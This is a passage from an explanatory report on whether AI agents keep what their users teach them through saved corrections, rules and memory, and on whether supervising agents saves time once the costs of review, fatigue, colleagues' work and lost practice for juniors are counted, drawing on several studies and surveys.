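Zhou and colleagues tested their own system, TellOnce, which turns each correction into a rule and, where possible, a check. AI models played users who corrected the agent during a learning period. The researchers then stopped all learning and gave the agent new tasks. In one set of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went against a user's preferences in 100% of exchanges without memory, 82% with the best competing system and 39% with TellOnce. Its success at the tasks barely changed.

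Feedback about quality can improve the work itself. In a separate test, TellOnce learned from 60 coding tasks before attempting 49 others. With those lessons, the same model's first attempts scored 38.6 out of 100, compared with 37.0 without them. After further conversation with a simulated user, the scores were 68.2 with the lessons and 62.8 without. For a smaller model, the lessons raised the final score by less than one point.

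Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAsset*, ran a comparison that is closer to office work, including research reports, helpdesk tasks and scheduling. Simulated users corrected an agent over several turns. The agent then repeated the same task or attempted a different one, with the lessons stored in various ways. These are the scores out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna:

| What the agent received | Same research and reporting tasks again | Different office tasks | Different multi-step procedures |
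|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier | 21.8 | 64.1 | 81.5 |
| Full record of the earlier conversations | 80.1 | 93.3 | 85.7 |
| A reusable procedure | 55.4 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0 | 60.7 | 89.8 | 83.2 |
| Rules and checks from TellOnce | 73.8 | 74.9 | 80.6 |
| LiveAsset | 92.5 | 95.6 | 86.1 |

Feedback helped most when the agent repeated the same task, as the sales agent does every Monday. On different tasks, the benefit ranged from large to almost nothing. Giving the agent the full record of past conversations worked better than every method of condensing it except LiveAsset, which the researchers built themselves. With another model, the full record also worked better than LiveAsset on the different office tasks. Condensing a conversation into a note evidently loses something useful, but an office can't give the agent every past conversation, so software would still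 have to pick the right ones.

LiveAsset stores each requirement with the reason for it. When the researchers removed the reasons, the share of requirements the agent met fell by 3 to 14 percentage points. The sales analyst's note might therefore work better if it explained that managers use the report to judge how much money the company kept.

Real corrections can be harder to learn from than simulated ones. Liu and colleagues examined 331 messages in which people corrected or clarified something for a coding agent, and 135 of them pointed out a problem without stating what the person wanted. If the analyst writes only that the North looks wrong, a system that saves the message word for word doesn't record what the analyst wanted. LiveAsset compares the work before and after each correction to infer what was missing.

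Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes one project that added a rule after each of nine kinds of mistake. None of the mistakes recurred in a combined 74 later opportunities. But no kind of mistake had more than ten opportunities to recur, and ten opportunities without a recurrence are consistent with a recurrence rate as high as 26%. The project also had no comparison without the rules, so some of the mistakes might not have recurred anyway.

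### The dispute about learning on the job

Patel thinks notes can't replace the way people learn. He spent more than 100 hours trying to use AI models for his podcast, on jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten and couldn't get them to improve the way his human editors had, by noticing small things for themselves and gradually learning what his audience liked.

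Patel's analogy is a saxophone lesson in which each student gets one attempt. After the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. Patel accepted that a model could pick up his style during a conversation, but it had lost that style by the next one. He thought there was an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does.

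Two replies below Patel's essay dispute parts of this. A co-author of the forecast *AI 2027* put the even chance at the end of 2028, expecting AI to speed up AI research. *AI 2027* also describes a cruder route, in which developers retrain a model every week and eventually every day, partly on data from its work. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that training on feedback could resemble human learning. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples, but that both weaknesses were shrinking. He also thought fairly simple fine-tuning would probably solve Patel's podcast problem, but that nobody had yet made it easy to use.

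Patel's claim that there is "no way to give a model high level feedback" is now too strong. Products routinely save corrections, and agents in the experiments followed many more of a user's preferences when they had records of earlier feedback. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a survey from October 2026, treats lasting memory as a way for agents to keep learning without changes to the model. It criticizes most existing methods as separate pieces of engineering rather than a system for learning.

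The saxophone analogy fits skills better than facts. Khatri's agents failed mainly because of poor design and coding mistakes, which the instruction files didn't fix. But an agent that starts work in a sales team already has the skills to add up orders and write a paragraph. It just doesn't know that refunds count, and one line of instruction can supply that fact.

Much of an agent's skill comes from its developer. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay reposted by Grilo (2026), Patel pointed out that AI companies were training particular skills into their models in advance, which would make little sense if the models were soon going to learn as people do. An employer benefits when the next model writes better reports, but that improvement doesn't come from anything the employer's staff taught.

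The hard cases fall between fact and skill, such as knowing which changes a regional manager will find interesting. Patel's editors learned such things over months, and none of these experiments followed an agent and a real team for that long.

### Stale, conflicting and wrongly shared lessons

A lasting correction can become wrong when the facts behind it change. Suppose the finance department starts counting each refund in the week of the original order. The analyst's note would then be wrong, but the agent would keep following it without any sign of trouble. The hook that compares totals would fail more visibly, because it would reject the report as soon as finance's figure changed.

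Adding a new note doesn't always solve the problem. Liu and colleagues describe a memory system that retrieved an outdated record even though it had also stored the correction. TellOnce compares each new correction with its existing rules and can revise or replace them, but Zhou and colleagues tested this mainly on small, controlled cases, not with people who kept changing their minds. Where possible, it is safer to keep the fact in one place that somebody already maintains. OpenAI's agent gets its information about many tables from the code that produces them, and software refreshes that information every day.

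Anthropic warns that shared instruction files tend to grow because every team adds to them and nobody deletes anything. Conflicts build up as a result, and Anthropic says Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory rules. The company recommends giving the file an owner and reviewing changes to it as carefully as changes to code. The owner can ask why someone wants a new rule, and that question might have exposed the conflict in Dhuri's file.

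Staff can also share a lesson too widely or too narrowly. If one regional manager likes figures rounded to the nearest thousand and the agent saves that preference for everyone, the finance team loses the exact totals it needs, and will probably notice and complain. If the analyst saves the refund rule only for themselves, a colleague's report will leave out refunds again, and the colleague may never find out that a correction exists.

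### What evidence would settle the matter

*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do office work, suggests testing whether a saved procedure reduces later rework across different reports. This is a better test than asking an agent to repeat the refund rule, which would show only that the software can find the note.

A company could run such a test on its own corrections. Each time someone corrected the agent, software would randomly save or discard the lesson. Reviewers who didn't know which lessons were saved would then record whether the agent repeated the mistake at the next opportunity. If mistakes recurred 30% of the time without a saved lesson and 15% with one, the company would need about 120 opportunities in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A busy team could collect those in a few months. The test should exclude lessons about safety or payments,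 because deliberately letting those mistakes recur would do too much harm.

The trial should also continue through at least one model update and include tasks that differ from the original. Reviewers would need to count new mistakes caused by saved lessons, because a system that applies every rule everywhere could prevent old errors and still make the work worse.

Testing Patel's objection requires a longer comparison. A team could assign the same reports to an agent with all its saved lessons from six months with the team and to a fresh copy of the same model with a good one-page brief. Regional managers would choose between the reports without knowing which agent wrote each one. If they couldn't tell the difference, six months of corrections would have taught the agent little that a page of instructions couldn't.

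## Whether supervision costs less than it saves

Teaching an agent isn't worthwhile if it takes more work than it saves, even if the lesson lasts. A manager can estimate whether it does for one task at a time by timing the work and making a few guesses.

### A test for a single task

Delegating a task to an agent pays when:

I + R + (p × C) + (m × L) < H

I is the time a person spends instructing the agent, and R is the time they spend reviewing its work. They find a fault with probability p, and repairing it takes C. They miss a fault with probability m, and somebody later loses L because of it. H is the time the task takes by hand, including time lost to the person's own mistakes.

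Suppose the weekly sales report takes the analyst 60 minutes by hand. These invented figures show the cost of delegating it, in minutes:

| | Untaught agent | Taught agent | Taught agent, hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewing | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Faults found, at 30 minutes each | 50% × 30 = 15 | 20% × 30 = 6 | 12% × 30 = 3.6 |
| Faults missed, at 150 minutes each | 10% × 150 = 15 | 4% × 150 = 6 | 12% × 150 = 18 |
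| Total | 65 | 32 | 31.6 |

At first the analyst would be better off writing the report by hand. Once the agent has notes about refunds and regional boundaries, delegating it saves 28 minutes a week.

A lesson that takes K minutes to teach and saves s minutes a run recovers the teaching time after K/s runs. If the analyst spends 120 minutes writing and testing the notes, and each report then takes 28 minutes less than writing it by hand, 120/28 is about 4.3, so the analyst makes up that time with the fifth report. The 33 minutes saved compared with the untaught agent is the wrong figure to use, because the analyst would otherwise write the report by hand.

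A weekly report reaches that point in about a month, but a quarterly one takes a year, and by then the business or the model may have changed. If the notes became useless after four reports, the analyst would have spent 120 minutes to save 112.

The last column of the table shows how an agent can seem to save more time than it does. The hurried analyst catches only half the faults. Their own time falls from 26 minutes to less than 14, but the total barely changes, because most of it now falls on the regional managers who rely on wrong figures.

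The answer also depends heavily on how much time a missed fault takes up. If it took up 1,500 minutes instead of 150, as it might when an agent pays suppliers, the job would take 86 minutes even with the taught agent, and the analyst should do it by hand. A more accurate model would help there, but it wouldn't reduce the 20 minutes of instructing and reviewing unless the analyst decided to do less of either.

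### Trials of time saved

The best-known trial comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Those tasks took 19% longer than the others, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them faster, and overestimated its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, according to a later survey report from METR (2026).

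That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the plausible ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

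METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Some people refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

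*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the data and estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. So developers seem to have had some idea of which tasks to delegate, and the tasks they held back may have offered even larger savings.

Estimates are much larger when they cover only work that people chose to give to an agent. METR (2026) analyzed records from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that Claude Code made such tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit. People who ran more agents at once may have saved more time, but people don't choose which tasks to give an agent at random.

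### Time saved and time spent waiting

An agent can save a person time even when it takes as long as the person would. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent called OpenHands with GitHub Copilot, which at the time mostly suggested code and answered questions. Twenty students who used Copilot regularly but had never used a coding agent spent 40 minutes with each. They completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot.

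Students spent 12.5 minutes on a correct solution with the agent, compared with 25.1 minutes with Copilot. But including the time the agent spent working, the total with the agent was 27.9 minutes. Whether students gained anything depends on what they did while they waited, and one wrote that they were "just kind of sitting there".

The comparison of times leaves out every failed attempt, so it omits the time lost to failures, a main part of the test above. It also compares two AI tools, with no group working by hand. The students were new to agents, so they may have been slower to instruct and check one than daily users would be. The study provides better evidence that an agent can shift work away from a person than it does about how much time a company would save.

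Students also tended to say they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though the difference could be due to chance. If they did understand the agent's work less well, changing it later might take longer and use up some of the time they had saved.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent said it made them three times as fast. METR also asked three differently worded questions about the value of what they produced, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

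People can be much faster without being much more productive, because an agent makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but doesn't matter much to the project. Those hours shouldn't all count as saved, since the researcher would never have spent them. H in the test should therefore be the smaller of the time the task takes by hand and the time the result is worth. If managers would value a 60-minute report at only 20 minutes of the analyst's time, it isn't worth 32 minutes of supervision.

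Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR's own employees, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures. It could see public results for two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may well be over-represented.

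In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, engineers described putting less effort into routine coding and testing, and moving from writing code to supervising code written by AI. Having to check that code and judge how far to trust it affected how much they felt they gained.

### Whether checking is more tiring than doing

The test treats every minute alike, but an hour spent checking an agent's work may be more tiring than an hour spent doing it.

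People can't easily judge this for themselves. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer science students read short pieces of code, half of them with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the students pressed a button as soon as they felt it, because people respond more slowly when their minds are busy. With AI, the students' reactions were 11.2% slower, yet they rated the work as no more demanding. They were still about 7% slower during a quiz afterwards, without the chatbot.

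Extra effort could be worthwhile if it improved understanding, but the students scored about the same with and without AI. Most scores were near the maximum, which may have hidden a real benefit. The students also had to use a chat window while reading the code, which is different from reading an agent's finished work. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with Chen's finding that students felt less mental strain with an agent than with Copilot.

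Fan and colleagues had 60 people complete three programming tasks, using AI in one of three ways or not at all, according to the CHI 2026 map's review of *When Help Hurts*. AI made them faster and more accurate and lowered their immediate workload. The researchers also estimated how much checking each person had to do from signs such as failed runs, pauses, rewritten code and switching between windows. The amount of checking partly explained the rise in stress and fatigue from task to task. But the researchers didn't randomly assign it, so people who were already tired may have paused and made mistakes more often. The experiment took place mostly in a single session, so it doesn't show what months of checking would do.

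BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) summarises the evidence from ordinary jobs, a survey of 1,488 workers at large American companies. People whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). One engineering manager, quoted by Rocking Robots, realised they were "working harder to manage the tools than to actually solve the problem".

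The researchers use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro gives higher rates for marketing (26%) and human resources (19%) than for software development (18%), but only about 9% for managers and leaders.

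A survey like this can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, because a company may give agents to people who are already overworked and would be tired anyway. The question about brain fry also named AI as the cause, which invites people to blame AI for fatigue that has other causes. People who reported brain fry also reported 39% more major errors. If supervising agents does cause errors on that scale, m in the test would rise through the day, and an analyst's tenth review would be worth less than the first.

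Making somebody responsible for an agent can add to that person's work. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), engineers described doing extra checking because they had to answer for what AI produced. One said they had to read the result "line by line" and that AI had not eased their mental load. A company that names an owner for every agent should expect this extra checking, and probably wants it, but should include the time it takes in R.

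In an October 2026 poll, most American workers who had trained a new employee thought getting good work from AI took just as much effort (Shorb, 2026, *Most workers say getting good work from AI takes as much effort*). This is weak evidence because it relies on people's memories of two very different kinds of work, and "effort" could mean an afternoon of writing instructions or a year of corrections. Whether equal effort is worthwhile also depends on how much work the agent then saves.

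### Costs that fall on colleagues

An agent may save its user time but leave a colleague to review the work, repair it or explain it to a customer. Senior engineers described this problem in *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026). One warned that AI can produce so much code that reviewers become exhausted and let through things they shouldn't.

Data on software projects are consistent with work piling up at the review stage. An O'Reilly article describes figures on 28 million workflows from CircleCI, which runs automatic tests for software teams. Activity was very high on the separate copies of projects where developers prepare changes, but the rate at which changes reached the main version was flat or falling. In the same article, an engineering director at Anthropic says that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, and that verification, review and security are now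 the bottlenecks. Longer delays before review could have several causes, but if reviewers are the bottleneck, saving an hour of writing may not get anything finished sooner.

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI was harder for someone else to change later. In the first phase, people who used AI were a median of 30.7% faster. The researchers then randomly assigned other developers code written with or without AI, and found no clear difference in how quickly or how well they could change it.

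This result is reassuring about AI assistants when a person still writes the code or follows it closely. But the experiment took place before agents came into wide use, and people who delegate a whole task may pass on code they don't understand. One junior engineer told Feng and colleagues of submitting such work, "It has my name on it, but I have no idea why it works."

An agent that frees an hour may be good for the company and still leave the employee with a longer day. Scientific American reports that a team from the University of California, Berkeley, studied one American technology company and found that employees took on more tasks and worked faster and for longer after adopting AI, although the company hadn't ordered them to use it. Some began writing prompts during lunch and breaks.

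### Staff under orders to use an assistant

Employees sometimes have to use an assistant even if they see no benefit in it. Sixteen of the 20 engineers in Feng's study said their company actively encouraged the use of AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a large medical-device company in China that went further and built an assistant that answered questions using company documents, customer records and regulations. The assistant looked well worth using for some jobs. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could put together a customer profile and a pitch in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60.

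Only 14.8% of staff tried the assistant in the first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month, and fined those who repeatedly fell short about 2% of their average monthly pay. Many people then tried the assistant for the first time. But 12% of those who used it in a given month submitted exactly 200 queries, and 31% of all queries either repeated an earlier one or had nothing to do with work. Use rose sharply toward the end of each month.

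Three months later, headquarters halved the target to 100. Branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall, and the number of useful queries did not clearly change. Among more than 500 sales employees, monthly sales rose by 7%.

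The sales figure is surprisingly large. If each query took two minutes, 29 fewer a month would save about an hour, well under 1% of a salesperson's working time. Perhaps sales staff gained most from being interrupted less at the end of the month, when they may also have been trying to close orders. Branches also chose when to switch, so the better-run ones may have switched first, although branches' sales had followed similar trends before the change.

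The assistant was a chatbot that couldn't act in the company's systems, so its users had less to supervise than an agent's users would. But a company could easily make the same mistake with agents by setting a target for the number of tasks delegated or lessons saved. Staff would probably meet the target by delegating tasks that fail the test above and saving notes that nobody needs.

### Juniors who get less practice

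Doing a task by hand can also help later, because the person may do it better next time. When an agent saves a junior accountant an hour of work, the accountant loses an hour of practice. A junior engineer in Feng's study described the same trade-off in asking an agent to do the work: "I might be faster this time but I might not be faster next time."

Feng and colleagues gave ten junior engineers 30 minutes to find three faults in an unfamiliar program with an agent's help. The engineers' average self-rated confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 out of 5 before the task to 3.3 afterwards, and six of the ten became less confident. The agent may not have caused the drop, because the study had no group that worked without one, and failing to find a difficult fault would shake most people's confidence. All three engineers who started at the top of the scale gave lower ratings afterwards,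 but they had no room to go up. Confidence is also different from skill, which the researchers didn't measure over time.

The interviews give more evidence of how people could lose practice. One junior always asked AI before trying to find a fault and, when the tool stopped working, noticed how dependent they had become. Another looked at Instagram while the agent ran. A senior engineer complained that juniors now reported problems without offering a theory of the cause.

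Others thought AI helped them learn. Juniors used it to get small examples they could experiment with, to ask basic questions when senior colleagues were busy, and to work on a wider range of tasks. One senior thought it could help juniors "create messes faster" and learn from them. How much juniors learn seems to depend largely on whether they try to understand the agent's work or simply accept it when the tests pass.

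A junior can't do either if the company no longer gives them the task. Senior engineers interviewed for *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) had built their skills through routine work, which earned them harder assignments. One described doing "a lot of so-called development grunt work". AI had since taken over that kind of work at his startup, with no measurable loss of productivity.

A company could therefore delegate entry-level work, pass the test every week and run short of capable supervisors some years later. No single team has much reason to prevent this, because the juniors it trains may leave. One remedy is to leave some tasks with juniors even when supervising an agent would take less time, and to treat the extra time as training. If the junior accountant spends 60 minutes on a report that would need 32 minutes of supervision, the extra time is 28 minutes. Seniors may lose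 skills too, but the evidence in Feng's study is mostly that several of them worried about it.

### Teaching a possible replacement

An employee who corrects an agent is also showing the company how to do the job without them. Citing several earlier studies, Gong and colleagues write that one reason people avoid AI is the fear that showing what it can do will threaten their jobs. They didn't test whether this fear explained the low use at the medical-device company.

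The fear of being replaced is reasonable. One senior engineer told Feng and colleagues that much of junior engineers' work "can be replaced with AI". A lesson that saves the company as much time in five weeks as it took to write may never benefit the analyst who wrote it, if the time saved goes into extra work or helps to justify cutting the analyst's job.

An employee with this fear can avoid teaching the agent without openly refusing, by fixing the commentary in the sales report by hand every Monday and never writing down why. Someone in a hurry may do the same, so a low number of saved lessons doesn't show that staff are afraid. There is little direct evidence on whether fear leads staff to hold back corrections.

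To test whether fear of job loss holds staff back, a company could promise randomly chosen teams that nobody would lose their job for a year because of work an agent took over. If those teams then saved more useful lessons than the others, fear was probably holding staff back. Staff would have to believe the promise, and convincing them may be the hardest part of the experiment.

### Counting everyone's time

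None of these studies adds up all the demands on staff included in the test. METR timed developers but not the colleagues who later worked with their code. Borg and colleagues studied this kind of later work, but not the time people spend teaching an agent over several months. The surveys cover tiredness but rely on self-reports.

METR has suggested improving its trials by means including shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning people to use AI for all of their work or none of it. That last change would make it even harder to recruit people who don't want to work without AI. A company can partly avoid the recruitment problem by giving every team an agent but choosing the starting dates at random, as the medical-device company's branches almost did by accident. Teams that start later provide the comparison, and nobody has to give up an agent they already use.

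The trial should run for at least six months on recurring office jobs, such as sales reports and supplier invoices. It should record the time people spend instructing, reviewing, repairing and teaching, and the time reviewers, managers and other colleagues spend on the result. Someone who doesn't know how each piece of work was produced should check a random sample in detail. The sample should include work done by hand, because people miss errors in their own reports too.

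If the total time per report typically varied by about 30 minutes either way, the company would need roughly 140 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-minute difference. In practice it would need more, because reports from the same team tend to be similar. Measuring rare and expensive mistakes would take far longer.

Time records alone would still not show the slower effects. Juniors could do similar tasks without AI at the start and end of the trial. A random sample of staff could also take the button test from White's experiment, once after a morning of reviewing and once after a morning of ordinary work. Testing the juniors again after two years would be better, though by then the company would probably be using a different agent.
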